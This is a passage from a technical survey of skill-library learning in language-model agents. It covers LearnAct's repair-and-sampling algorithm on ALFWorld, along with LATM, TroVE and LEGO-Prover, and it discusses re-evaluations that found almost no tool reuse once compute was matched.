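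The models are less predictable than the games. Ma and colleagues report GPT-4's success rate on ALFWorld as 46.3%, plus or minus 20.3 points. If adding a library raised that agent's score by ten points in a single run, the gain would be weak evidence that the library helped.

The same regularity also makes the tasks easier. Each task type has only two goal templates, so an agent can tell from the word "hot" which procedure it needs, and this makes ALFWorld a weak test of choosing from a large library. Observations follow templates too, so a function can find the apple by matching a string. In the visual simulator, BUTLER's success on unseen tasks fell from 10% to 3% when Shridhar and colleagues gave it goals in people's own words. Current language models would have little trouble with "chill" in place of "cool", but code that searches for exact phrases could still fail.

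ALFWorld also leaves out the original tasks that involve slicing objects or using portable containers such as bowls. An agent's stored procedures therefore can't fail by cutting up something it needed whole or by moving a bowl's contents along with the bowl. The text version also ignores size, so an agent can put a large pot into a small microwave. BUTLER solved 35% of unseen tasks in text. In the visual simulator it solved 26%, even when Shridhar and colleagues gave it perfect object recognition and let it teleport between places.

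## LearnAct: actions created and repaired from failed attempts

Voyager stored a program once it had worked and did not repair it afterwards. LearnAct, which Zhao and colleagues presented in February 2024, learns mostly by revising functions after they are first written. A language model writes a few Python functions before the agent has attempted anything. The agent tries them on three practice tasks, and the model rewrites the ones that fail. The agent is a plain Act agent, which does not write out its reasoning or keep lessons from past attempts, so any advantage over Act on new tasks must come from the functions and their accompanying instructions.

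### The algorithm

LearnAct separates the model that writes functions, the learner F, from the model that uses them, the agent G. It starts with the base actions A₀, the standing instructions π₀ and M training tasks.

1. ActionCreation: the learner reads the task instructions and proposes several functions. Each must combine at least two base actions and take all its values as inputs, so that no function has "cabinet 2" written into it. The learner then writes a description of each function and a worked example of a task solved with it.
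2. SolveProblem: the agent attempts every training task, choosing from the base actions and the current functions, until it succeeds or runs out of steps.
3. SelectErrorCase: the program picks a failed attempt that contains a faulty step, such as an action with an unmet precondition, an action that had no effect, or a misspelt name. If the faulty step was a call to a learned action, the program looks for the base action inside it that went wrong.
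4. ActionLearn: the learner receives the functions, the trajectory and the error message. It has to give a reason for the failure and then either rewrite the code or add a note to the description about how to use the function. A rewrite can change several functions or add a new one, and the learner then writes new descriptions and examples to match.
5. Sampling: the program runs ActionLearn four times, which gives four candidate versions of the whole set. The agent tries the training tasks with each, and the program keeps the version with the highest score.

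Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the agent solves all the training tasks without a faulty action, or until a fixed number of rounds is over. The score of a candidate is

μ = p_succ + p_stepacc

where p_succ is the share of training tasks the agent solves and p_stepacc is the share of its steps that execute successfully. The second term separates candidates when none of them solves anything, which is useful early on. But with three training tasks, p_succ can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and a large difference in valid steps can outweigh a solved task. A candidate that solves two of the three tasks with 90% valid steps scores 1.57. One that solves all three with 55% valid steps scores 1.55, so the program discards it.

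Valid steps are also a poor predictor of success, as GPT-4's results on AgentBoard's puzzles showed. SelectErrorCase looks for steps that went wrong, so if every step has an effect but the plan is bad, it finds no faulty step for the learner to repair.

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues give the procedure a Bayesian reading. Ordinary reinforcement learning holds the action set fixed and searches for a good policy. Here the action set A and its instructions π_A are unknown as well, and the aim is to find a pair that is probable given the maximum reward:

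p(A, π_A | r = r_max) ∝ p(A, π_A) · E[p(r = r_max | s₁, …, s_T)]

The expectation is over the state sequences that the agent reaches with that pair. ActionCreation is analogous to the prior, the first factor, because it draws on GPT-4's existing knowledge of kitchens or cocktails, and ActionLearn is analogous to the update. No step computes a probability. Instead, the program generates four changes, keeps the best one and repeats.

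The Bayesian reading does make clear that only the repairs and the choice between candidates depend on what happened when the agent acted. GPT-4 writes the first set of functions from the instructions, without using the agent's own attempts, much as a programmer might after reading a manual.

### A repair that went wrong

The appendix shows a bad repair to an ALFWorld function, `find_and_take`, after it failed. The function receives the name of an object and the name of a place. Its first version goes to the place, checks whether the game's reply lists the object, and takes it if so. It doesn't search the room, so the agent still has to decide where to look next.

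The agent called the function on cabinet 2, and the call failed because the cabinet was closed. The error message was unusually helpful because it included this reason. A short, correct repair would have been to open the place first if the reply indicated that it was closed. Instead, the learner made the decision depend on the place's name. The new version tries to open anything whose name doesn't start with "shelf" or "countertop", then takes the object only if the reply contains "is open".

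Zhao and colleagues note that the place's name is the wrong condition to check. Reading the code shows that the repair also broke cases that had worked before.

| Where the object is | First version | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| In a closed cabinet | fails | opens the cabinet and takes the object |
| On a shelf or countertop | takes the object | goes there but doesn't take it |
| On a desk | takes the object | tries to open the desk and doesn't take the object |

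A shelf has no door, so the game never describes it as open, and the line that takes the object never runs. The agent can still recover by taking the object with the base actions, which remain available. The sampling step could also catch the mistake, but only if one of the three practice tasks has its object on a shelf, a desk or something similar. If all three objects are in cabinets and fridges, the broken function gets a perfect score.

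Reflexion did no better in a similar situation. In one attempt, the agent saw a closed cabinet and didn't open it. The learner then advised making sure a place is open or accessible before interacting with it. Zhao and colleagues consider this advice misleading. An agent could follow it by avoiding closed cabinets.

### Results with GPT-4

For each task type, Zhao and colleagues chose three instances at random for learning and tested on the rest. If the ALFWorld instances were the usual 134 unseen tasks, 116 remained for testing. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. GPT-4 was always the learner, for both LearnAct and the baselines, while the agent was either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

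The Voyager in this comparison is a simplified reimplementation. It writes functions as code and runs basic checks on them, but it has no Minecraft curriculum and never revises a function after practice. Zhao and colleagues say it can be regarded as LearnAct without the iterative learning. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, in percent, with GPT-4 as the agent.

| Task type | Act | Act + Reflexion | ReAct + Reflexion | Voyager version | LearnAct |
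|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 77.7 | 71.4 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| Clean, then put | 50.5 | 47.5 | 54.0 | 60.8 | 76.2 |
| Heat, then put | 13.0 | 6.8 | 39.9 | 27.9 | 53.2 |
| Cool, then put | 42.8 | 35.1 | 62.9 | 49.7 | 72.0 |
| Examine under a lamp | 40.8 | 80.2 | 57.6 | 68.6 | 64.5 |
| Put two objects | 66.6 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 81.5 |
| Average | 48.6 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 58.0 | 72.2 |

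The 32% improvement over ReAct with Reflexion given in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 54.7% to 72.2%. The absolute difference is 17.5 percentage points, or about 20 of the 116 tasks.

If each task counts once, the standard error of the difference between two of these agents is about 6 points. LearnAct's lead over ReAct with Reflexion is nearly three times that, and its 14.2-point lead over the Voyager version is more than twice that, so neither is likely to be due to chance in which tasks were tested. But the estimate leaves out chance variation in the learning. Each run produces one set of functions per task type, so three runs give only three outcomes of the learning process for each type.

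LearnAct scored 40 points higher than Act on heating tasks, 29 on cooling and 26 on cleaning, but only 8 on putting an object somewhere. This is roughly consistent with the functions preventing errors in the middle of longer procedures. The simple tasks have fewer steps to get wrong, and Act already solved most of them.

LearnAct did worse than two other methods on one task type, examining an object under a lamp. It scored 64.5%, against 80.2% for Act with Reflexion and 68.6% for the Voyager version. The test had about 15 lamp tasks, so LearnAct trailed Act with Reflexion by two or three tasks per run and the Voyager version by less than one. Act with Reflexion solved only 6.8% of the heating tasks, so written advice was not a generally better way to learn.

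On the four planning puzzles, LearnAct averaged 82.8% with GPT-4. The AgentBoard agent, using GPT-4 without learned actions, solved 62% of these puzzles, though the prompts and the selection of problems may differ. Zhao and colleagues also tried Code as Policies, a method in which the model writes a complete program for the task before it sees any result. It did worse on the puzzles than agents that observe as they go. They didn't run it on ALFWorld, because the model would have to write the program before finding out where the objects are.

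### The same functions in the hands of GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 Turbo received functions that GPT-4 had written and repaired, so this part of the experiment tests transfer to a new model. Its average on ALFWorld rose from 24.8% with Act to 35.8% with LearnAct. The best baseline, Act with Reflexion, instead gave GPT-3.5 Turbo advice that GPT-4 had written, and it scored 27.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore scored 8.5 points higher with GPT-4's code than with its advice.

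Adding functions without repairing them made the weaker model, GPT-3.5, perform worse. It scored 18.3% with the Voyager version, 6.5 points below Act, whereas GPT-4 gained 9.4 points from the same kind of functions. Perhaps only GPT-4 could work around a faulty function by returning to the base actions.

Even after repair, the functions helped GPT-3.5 on only some task types. Its success rate rose from 13.0% to 30.3% on heating tasks and from 14.2% to 42.0% on cooling tasks, but fell from 48.1% to 24.1% on lamp tasks and from 23.6% to 16.9% on two-object tasks. With the same model, ReAct with Reflexion solved 39.3% of the two-object tasks, more than twice as many as LearnAct. GPT-4 did much better with LearnAct than with Act on both the lamp and two-object tasks, so it could use the functions, but apparently not every model could. An agent with a learned action no longer has to decide each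 step inside the procedure, but it still has to decide when to call the action and with which inputs.

Zhao and colleagues did not let GPT-3.5 write its own functions. Their result shows that a strong model can write useful functions for a weak one, but not that GPT-3.5 could have extended its own action set.

### Repair and selection depend on each other

The ablations remove one part of LearnAct at a time. These are the success rates in percent with GPT-4 as the agent.

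| Version | Planning puzzles | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full LearnAct | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| Sampling only, no repair | 73.4 | 60.2 |
| Repair with one candidate per round | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| Notes but no rewriting of functions | 75.3 | 62.0 |
| Rewriting but no notes | 80.8 | 71.5 |
| No descriptions in the agent's prompt | 78.5 | 72.4 |
| No usage examples in the agent's prompt | 77.4 | 65.4 |

The Voyager version, with neither repair nor sampling, scored 58.0% on ALFWorld. Adding sampling alone raised the score by 2.2 points, and adding repair alone raised it by 4.4. Adding both raised it by 14.2, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The standard error is around 6 points, so the small differences mean little, but on the planning puzzles, removing either part also lowered the score by more than 9 points.

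The failed repair of `find_and_take` suggests an explanation. A language model often misdiagnoses a failure, and a wrong repair can damage a function that mostly worked. If the program gets only one repair and always accepts it, the harm from bad repairs offsets most of the benefit from good ones. If it gets four and uses a test to choose between them, it can discard most of the bad ones. Sampling without repair only chooses among first drafts, all of which may overlook closed cabinets.

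The gap between full LearnAct and sampling only is the closest thing in the paper to a measure of learning from failures. It is 12.0 points on ALFWorld and 9.4 on the puzzles. (Sampling also draws on experience in a weaker sense, because it uses the results of practice to choose a draft.)

Notes made almost no difference. Leaving them out lowered scores by 0.7 points on ALFWorld and 2.0 on the puzzles. The learner wrote a note in only 8% of its repairs on ALFWorld and 14% on the puzzles, and otherwise changed the code.

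The agent depends more on the worked examples than on the descriptions. On ALFWorld, removing the descriptions did not change the score, while removing the examples lowered it by 6.8 points. Zhao and colleagues found that the examples were often incorrect and suggest that they still helped by encouraging the agent to use the functions. On the puzzles, where actions have many preconditions, the descriptions added 4.3 points. One description reverses the order of blocks in a tower, so better descriptions might have helped more.

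The examples also affect the comparison with the baselines. Every agent got one example trajectory, but LearnAct's prompt also contains an example of the new functions in use. In Blocksworld both examples have the same goal, so the agent sees two solutions to the same kind of problem. The choice of examples can matter a lot, as ReAct's scores showed. Without the usage examples, LearnAct still scored 65.4% on ALFWorld, 10.7 points above ReAct with Reflexion.

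### Two rounds of learning, then decline

The number of functions hardly changed during learning, going from an average of 3.44 to 3.50 per set on ALFWorld and from 3.75 to 3.83 on the puzzles. LearnAct improves a handful of functions rather than building a growing library as Voyager does. The functions are few enough to all fit in the prompt, so the agent never has to search for the right one. Zhao and colleagues report that agents called the functions more often after learning and that more of those calls succeeded.

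Performance was best after two rounds and then declined. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They argue that an agent always makes some mistakes, so a learner that keeps correcting the ones it sees ends up writing special cases for its training tasks.

The procedure doesn't guard against this, because LearnAct chooses between candidates using the same three tasks that supplied the errors. If all four candidates would solve 60% of new tasks and their results were independent, each would have a 22% chance (0.6³) of solving all three practice tasks, and the chance that at least one did would be 62%. In most rounds, then, at least one candidate would get a perfect score despite being no better than the others. In reality the candidates' results are correlated because they face the same tasks, but three tasks are still very few for telling a good repair from a lucky one.

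The published algorithm also cannot return to an earlier version. It compares the four new versions only with one another, so it accepts one of them even if all four are worse than the version they came from. At the end it returns the last version, not the best one it found. Including the current version as a fifth candidate would address the first problem, and using a separate set of practice tasks to choose between candidates would address the overfitting more directly. ALFWorld has thousands of training tasks, so the obstacle would have been the cost of running GPT-4.

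None of this inflates the 72.2% by itself, since the test tasks played no part in writing or choosing the functions. But if Zhao and colleagues chose two rounds after seeing the test scores for each number of rounds, the 72.2% is the best of several scores and probably a little too high.

### How even the comparison was

Zhao and colleagues give the complexity of learning as O(MKI), where M is the number of training tasks, K the number of candidates and I the number of rounds. With three tasks, four candidates and two rounds, LearnAct makes about 24 practice attempts per task type, more than the number of ALFWorld test tasks per type, which is about 19. Act makes no practice attempts.

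Reflexion also got practice, but only LearnAct had four candidates per round. The ablation with one candidate is a more even comparison, with about six practice attempts per type. In that ablation, LearnAct's lead over ReAct with Reflexion shrinks from 17.5 points to 7.7, and its lead over the Voyager version shrinks to 4.4. Reflexion might also have improved if it had chosen among four candidate lessons per round using the same score. A test that gave every method the same compute for model calls would show how much of the lead comes from storing experience as code.

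Another problem with the Voyager comparison is that Zhao and colleagues removed Voyager's revision step. The original rewrote a program for up to four rounds, using error messages and a critic, before it stored anything. Without that step, the baseline is a useful ablation of LearnAct but a weak version of Voyager. The public code, *LearnAct* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), has run options for LearnAct and five baselines but not for the Voyager version, so outsiders can't easily check that row of the table.

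LearnAct's agent may also have been able to run more base actions within the step limit. The published algorithm counts each choice the agent makes as one step, and a call to a learned action is one choice however many base actions it runs. Readers may well see this as a legitimate benefit of learned actions, but Act might also have found more objects with more steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having learned actions from the effect of running more base actions.

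This effect appears in Gripper, the ball-carrying puzzle. *Skill-Acquisition in LLM Agents*, a university course project by Garcia-Baza, Merrill and Spielvogel, modified LearnAct and tested it on 17 Gripper problems with a limit of 20 steps. Its example of a learned function carries the balls one at a time in a single gripper and returns to the first room after each. For six balls this takes 24 base actions, while a robot that used both grippers would need only 17. The agent still succeeds within the 20-step limit because the whole function counts as one step.

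The same project gives some evidence that the first draft of a function matters as much as the repairs, though it covers only one puzzle with few problems. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, Garcia-Baza and colleagues report success rates of 2% for the Voyager version, 45% for LearnAct and 85% for their own variant. In the variant, GPT-3.5 first describes the functions needed, a smaller model specialised in Python writes the code, and GPT-3.5 checks the result before the agent tries it. When GPT-3.5 also wrote the code, the success rate was 58.8%. When the Python model had to both devise and write the functions in one step, as LearnAct's prompt requires, the success rate was zero.

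### One task type at a time

LearnAct tests its agent only on new instances of task types it has practised. For example, the agent practises on three heating tasks and then heats other objects in other kitchens. Each task type has its own practice tasks and its own few functions, so the experimenter has already decided which functions belong to which tasks.

Zhao and colleagues could have run harder tests with little extra work. All six ALFWorld task types require the agent to find and pick up an object, and heating and cooling differ only in one appliance and one command. They could have given the agent the functions from the heating tasks and tested it on cooling or lamp tasks, to see whether a repaired function is useful beyond the goal it was written for. They could also have pooled the functions from all six types, about 21 in total, and let the agent choose among them, to see whether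 it can recognise when a function from another task type is useful.

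## LATM, TroVE and LEGO-Prover: tools made for reasoning problems

Zhao and colleagues sorted LearnAct's tasks by type before it practised on them. Mathematics problems rarely come sorted, so a system that writes tools for them also has to discover which problems have something in common. The model writes a program or a formal proof rather than acting in a kitchen or game world, and a learned action (a "tool" in this literature) is a Python function or a proved lemma that later solutions can use. LATM, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, all from 2023 and early 2024, reported good results with such tools. Other researchers later counted how often tools from TroVE and LEGO-Prover were reused on a second problem, and found that they almost never were.

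### LATM: one function per problem type

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM; Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between an expensive model and a cheap one. GPT-4 writes one Python function for each type of problem, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answers new problems of that type by calling that function.

Making a tool takes three steps. GPT-4 reads three solved problems and writes a generic function, trying again if the code crashes. It then turns three more problems into function calls and checks the answers. If a check fails, GPT-4 may correct the call but not the function. Finally, it combines the function and the successful calls, which serve as worked examples, into a prompt for GPT-3.5.

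One type of problem gives clues about the order of five books on a shelf, such as that the gray book is to the right of the orange one. GPT-4 wrote a function that goes through the 120 possible orders until one satisfies every clue. GPT-3.5 only has to translate each clue into a line of code.

Cai and colleagues tested 240 new problems of each of six types. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Problem type | GPT-3.5, no tool | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4, no tool |
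|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

Without a tool, the models reasoned step by step in words on the first four types and answered directly on the last two, so the last two rows somewhat overstate how much the tool helped.

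Some of the gain comes from using code, regardless of which model writes it. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid function in all five trials for brackets, sorting and remainders. It failed every trial on the other three task types, mostly because its functions fitted only the examples it had seen. GPT-4 succeeded in three or four trials out of five on those types, so it contributed functions that GPT-3.5 could not write itself.

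Code also transferred better than text. When GPT-3.5 received examples of GPT-4's written reasoning instead of a function, it solved 36.8% of the ordering problems, fewer than it solved with examples written by people.

LATM learns little from failure. The checking step helped GPT-4 correct a mistake in only two of 60 trials, and it mainly supplied worked examples. Reuse is guaranteed because the experimenters defined the problem types and every problem of a type calls the same function. In a separate test that mixed the six types, GPT-3.5 picked the right function 95% of the time.

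### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose making a tool costs L, answering a problem with the expensive model costs C, and answering it with the cheap model and the tool costs c. Each use saves C − c, so the tool has paid for itself after

n* = L / (C − c)

problems. Cai and colleagues put the price of a GPT-4 call at more than 15 times that of a GPT-3.5 call. Set c to 1 and C to 15, and suppose that making the tool takes ten GPT-4 calls, retries included. Then L is 150, the saving is 14 per problem, and the tool pays for itself with the eleventh problem. Over 240 problems, the total is 390 with the tool and 3,600 with GPT-4 alone.

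Only someone who would otherwise have paid for GPT-4 saves money. A user of plain GPT-3.5 spends the 150 to get better answers.

In a mixed stream of problems, the harness also has to check whether a suitable tool exists. If the check costs d and a share q of the problems has a fitting tool, the average saving per incoming problem falls to q(C − c) − d. If the check is one cheap call (d = 1) and half of the problems have a fitting tool, the saving is 6, and a set of tools that cost 150 pays for itself after 25 problems. At the same d, if fewer than one problem in 14 has a fitting tool, the checks cost more than the tools save and the library never pays for itself. Whether a library saves money therefore depends mainly on q, the rate of reuse.

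### TroVE: a toolbox built while answering

CREATOR and CRAFT, both from 2023, worked on less uniform problems. CREATOR has the model write new functions for each problem and doesn't share them between problems. CRAFT builds a toolbox from training problems beforehand, removes duplicates and retrieves tools as new problems arrive. *TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) compared both with its own method on algebra problems, using GPT-4 for all three. CREATOR had 875 functions, CRAFT had 282 and TroVE had 16. TroVE was slightly more accurate, at 72% against 65% for CREATOR and 68% for CRAFT.

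TroVE starts with an empty toolbox and answers problems one after another. It has no training set, and nobody tells it whether an answer was right. For each problem the model writes 15 programs, five in each of three modes:

- Skip: use ordinary Python and ignore the toolbox.
- Create: write a new helper function and use it in the solution.
- Import: use a function from the toolbox.

The harness runs all 15 programs, discards those that crash and takes the most common answer. It breaks ties by choosing the program with the fewest operations. If the selected program contains a new function, the harness adds it to the toolbox.

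The vote takes the place of a verifier. It works because correct programs give the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to give different answers. If four of 15 programs give the right answer and no wrong answer occurs more than three times, the vote selects the right answer even though most of the programs are wrong.

Every 200 problems, TroVE deletes functions used fewer than ½ log₁₀ n times, where n is the number of problems so far. This threshold is 1.15 at the first deletion and doesn't reach two until the ten-thousandth problem, so until then a function needs only two uses to survive.

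The main experiments used CodeLlama-7B, a small open-weight model, and included 3,201 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems in seven subjects. Averaged over the subjects, TroVE solved 20% and a baseline that used only the skip mode solved 12%. Wang, Neubig and Fried attributed the gain to reusable functions, but sharing may not have been the main cause. In their table, a third method that wrote new functions for every problem and never shared them averaged about 18%, so around two thirds of the gain was available without a toolbox.

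### Three reuses in 3,201 questions

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether TroVE used its toolbox. There were no public logs, so they reran the system on the same questions, and their accuracy came within two points of the original. The final toolboxes for the seven subjects held 15 learned functions in total, and those for algebra, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus held none.

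Only two of the 15 functions appeared again in a correct solution. TroVE reused a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

Even if all three reuses turned a wrong answer into a right one, they would add only 0.1 points to the accuracy, while the reported gain was about eight points. In the break-even formula, q is about 0.1%. The deletion rule doesn't explain the low count, because it keeps any function with two uses, though it may have deleted some functions that would have become useful later. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues left out stored import statements, such as the line that loads Python's math module. A model can write these without the toolbox, so nobody can tell whether it copied them from there.

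They then removed the import mode and divided its five samples between the other two, giving eight programs in skip mode and seven in create mode. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and it also rose in counting and intermediate algebra. Two of the three increases were statistically significant. Accuracy fell slightly in geometry, the only other subject they tested, where the toolbox held nothing but import statements. On these subjects, the five samples seem to have been slightly more useful when the model was asked to ignore the toolbox than when it was asked to use it.

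### The same number of samples for both sides

Something else must have raised TroVE's score. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) looked at how many programs each method could write. TroVE chose among 15, so they gave the baseline 15 as well, all written in skip mode, and used the same vote to choose among them. A comparison is compute-matched when both methods use the same number of model calls or tokens, and this one matched the number of calls.

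With 15 samples the baseline solved 24% of the questions. TroVE, run from its published code, solved 22%.

The code also contained a mistake that lowered TroVE's accuracy. The paper describes one vote among all 15 programs, but the code first picked a winner within each mode and then chose among the three winners. Suppose that each mode produces the right answer twice and a wrong answer three times, with a different wrong answer in each mode. The right answer should win, because it has six of the 15 votes and each wrong answer has three. But the code picks the wrong answer in every mode, so it can only choose among wrong answers at the end. With a single vote, TroVE's accuracy rose to 25%. These are the accuracies in percent with the corrected vote.

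| Programs per question | Baseline | TroVE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | – |
| 3 | 18 | 19 |
| 6 | 21 | 22 |
| 9 | 23 | 24 |
| 12 | 23 | 25 |
| 15 | 24 | 25 |

The number of programs matters far more than the choice between the two methods. TroVE's remaining lead of one point is not statistically significant. TroVE also took 148 hours of computing, compared with 84 for the other method.

Sesterhenn and colleagues suspect that the original baseline wrote only one program per question. The numbers support this more strongly than their table suggests. The original scores of 12% for the baseline and 20% for TroVE give each of the seven subjects equal weight, while the rerun gives each question equal weight. Weighted by question, the original scores are about 14% and 22%. These match the scores for the baseline with one program and for TroVE run from its published code. The original comparison therefore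 probably gave TroVE 15 samples per question and the baseline one.

Both methods often generate a correct program that the vote fails to select. At least one of the 15 programs was right for 43% of the questions with the baseline and 44% with TroVE, so perfect selection would add 19 points to both.

TroVE has one small advantage that doesn't depend on reuse. Its three prompts produce more varied answers, 5.5 different ones per question compared with 4.8. When Sesterhenn and colleagues pooled five runs to get 75 programs per question, TroVE's lead grew to 2.6 points. Varying the prompts could give the same benefit without storing any functions.

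They also quickly checked three sets of table questions, with one run each. Given 15 samples, the baseline scored 46%, 25% and 15%, compared with 43%, 20% and 9% for the original baseline. TroVE's published scores were 47%, 21% and 18%.

### LEGO-Prover: a library of proved lemmas

Formal mathematics seems better suited to a library. Isabelle is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and any lemma it accepts is certainly correct. Mathematicians also routinely cite earlier lemmas. *LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) turns proofs written in ordinary language into proofs that Isabelle accepts, and keeps the lemmas it proves along the way.

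The system has two parts, which run at the same time and share a database. The prover works on the problems:

1. It rewrites the ordinary-language proof as a list of steps and proposes lemmas that might help. These proposals, still unproved, go into a store of requests.
2. It retrieves several proved lemmas from the library that resemble the requests or the problem.
3. It writes a complete formal proof, in which it may copy the retrieved lemmas, adapt them or write new ones.
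4. Isabelle checks the result. Proved lemmas go into the library, even if the whole proof fails, and failed lemmas go back into the store of requests.

The evolver works on the library. It picks requests and tries to prove them. It also takes existing lemmas and asks the model to make them more useful, for example by replacing a fixed number with a variable. New lemmas must pass Isabelle's check and not be too similar to ones in the library. By default, three copies of the prover run alongside eight copies of the evolver.

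The tests used miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from high-school competitions and similar sources, split equally into validation and test sets. LEGO-Prover attempted each problem up to 100 times, using versions of GPT-3.5. Given proofs written by people, it solved 55.3% of the validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 48.0% and 45.5% for the best earlier system. Its library grew to 22,532 lemmas during the tests.

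To measure the library's contribution, Wang, Xin and colleagues removed it and made 50 attempts per validation problem. The share of problems solved fell from 50.4% to 47.1%, a difference of eight problems out of 244. The gap widened as the attempts went on, which they took as a sign that the prover improves as its library grows. But the version without a library also had no evolver, so it made far fewer model calls.

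LEGO-Prover also reports a manual reading of the successful proofs. Retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of 135 solved problems. About half of these proofs copied the lemma, and the rest contained a new lemma modelled on it.

### Using a lemma once is not reusing it

Those counts show how many proofs used something from the library, but not whether any lemma helped with more than one problem. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked for such reuse in the released logs, which contain 495 successful proofs from four runs. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas, 1,233 had been in the prompt when the prover found a proof. Exactly one appeared word for word in two proofs. Because the prover may change a lemma slightly when it copies it, they also searched for the names alone. Six names occurred in two proofs, and none occurred in three.

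Their follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), explicitly distinguishes decomposing a problem from learning a library. A system decomposes a problem when it breaks it into parts, proves each part and assembles the result. It has learned a library only if the parts also help solve other problems. A lemma that appears in n + 1 proofs has been reused n times, so a lemma that appears in only one proof has not been reused.

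One of the copied lemmas was useful for its proof, but it is hard to think of another problem that needs it. The problem was to find the smallest value of (xy − 1)² + (x + y)², which is 1. The expression expands to x² + y² + x²y² + 1, and the retrieved lemma, named "step3" in the library, is that this exact sum is at least 1.

For the 2025 paper, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran LEGO-Prover with three newer OpenAI models. With GPT-4o-mini, it produced 189 successful proofs, of which 13 contained a retrieved lemma word for word and 47 contained the name of one, so the model could use the library. But no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs with any of the models. One lemma's name appeared in two proofs, but the step was wrong and an automatic correction replaced it.

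A library could still help in a less direct way. Wang, Xin and colleagues had said that many lemmas serve as examples to imitate. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call this "soft reuse" and measured it with a similarity score, which in effect is

s = 1 − d/N

where N is the number of words and symbols in the lemma, and d is the smallest number of them that one must delete or replace before the rest appears in the proof in the same order. Additions cost nothing, since a proof is normally longer than the lemmas in it. If a lemma has 20 symbols and five of them have to change, s is 0.75. A copied lemma scores 1.

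Any two pieces of Isabelle code share some symbols, so the score needs a baseline. The researchers compared lemmas that the prover had retrieved with lemmas from the same library that it had not. More of the retrieved lemmas had a high score for their best match in a single proof, which suggests that the prover did imitate them. But the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in lemmas that matched two different proofs. Among solved problems, soft reuse was indistinguishable from zero once the required similarity reached 0.7.

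The score depends on the text, so it would miss a lemma that suggested a strategy but left no trace in the wording. An experiment in the 2024 paper also covers this possibility by giving each problem its own database, so that no lemma could pass between problems in any form. In each of two runs on 12 problems with GPT-4o-mini, the full system solved only one more problem than the separated version. The lemmas that might have helped with the extra problems were very basic, such as the fact that a square is never negative.

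### What LEGO-Prover costs

If reuse doesn't explain why LEGO-Prover did better than earlier systems, its number of model calls might. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared it with Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a simpler system that asks the model to turn the ordinary-language proof directly into a formal one. The original comparison gave both systems the same number of attempts, but each LEGO-Prover attempt includes an extra planning step and a share of the evolver's work. A LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as one by the simpler system with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

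The table gives success rates in percent. In the last column, LEGO-Prover has only the 4 to 17 attempts that fit within the simpler system's budget.

| Model and number of test problems | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 244 | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, about 49 | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, about 24 | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

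With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover led a simpler system by six to eight points when both had the same number of attempts, but it had no clear lead at equal cost. Three further tests on 12 or 24 problems had similar results. With GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested on all the problems, the simpler system was ahead from the start.

Stopping LEGO-Prover after a few attempts might seem unfair, because its library has had little time to grow. So the researchers also let LEGO-Prover finish and gave the simpler system more attempts until it had spent about as much. The simpler system stayed level or ahead throughout, although with o3-mini the researchers ran out of money before the budgets were equal.

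### How extra attempts can look like learning

When a verifier can recognise a correct answer, more attempts raise the chance of solving a problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, one attempt solves the problem 5% of the time, six attempts 26% and fourteen 51%. Repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent, so the actual gain is smaller, but it can still be much larger than the gains of a few percentage points that papers on skill libraries usually report.

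Self-correction is harder to distinguish from library learning because it can use the same components. Suppose LEGO-Prover fails to prove a lemma while working on a problem. The lemma goes into the store of requests, the evolver proves it, and the prover retrieves it on the next attempt at the same problem and succeeds. The library has grown, the proof contains a lemma from it, and the success rate has risen with the number of attempts. All of this would happen even if no lemma helped with any other problem. The widening gap in LEGO-Prover's original ablation is also consistent with this explanation, because the evolver keeps working while the attempts continue.

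For this reason, accuracy alone can't show whether a system has learned a library. Each of the critics' experiments addresses part of the alternative explanation. Counting the tools used across problems measures direct reuse. Giving each problem a separate database blocks transfer between problems but still allows self-correction. Equalizing compute removes the benefit of extra attempts. In 2025, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues knew of no other work on libraries written by language models that had controlled for compute.

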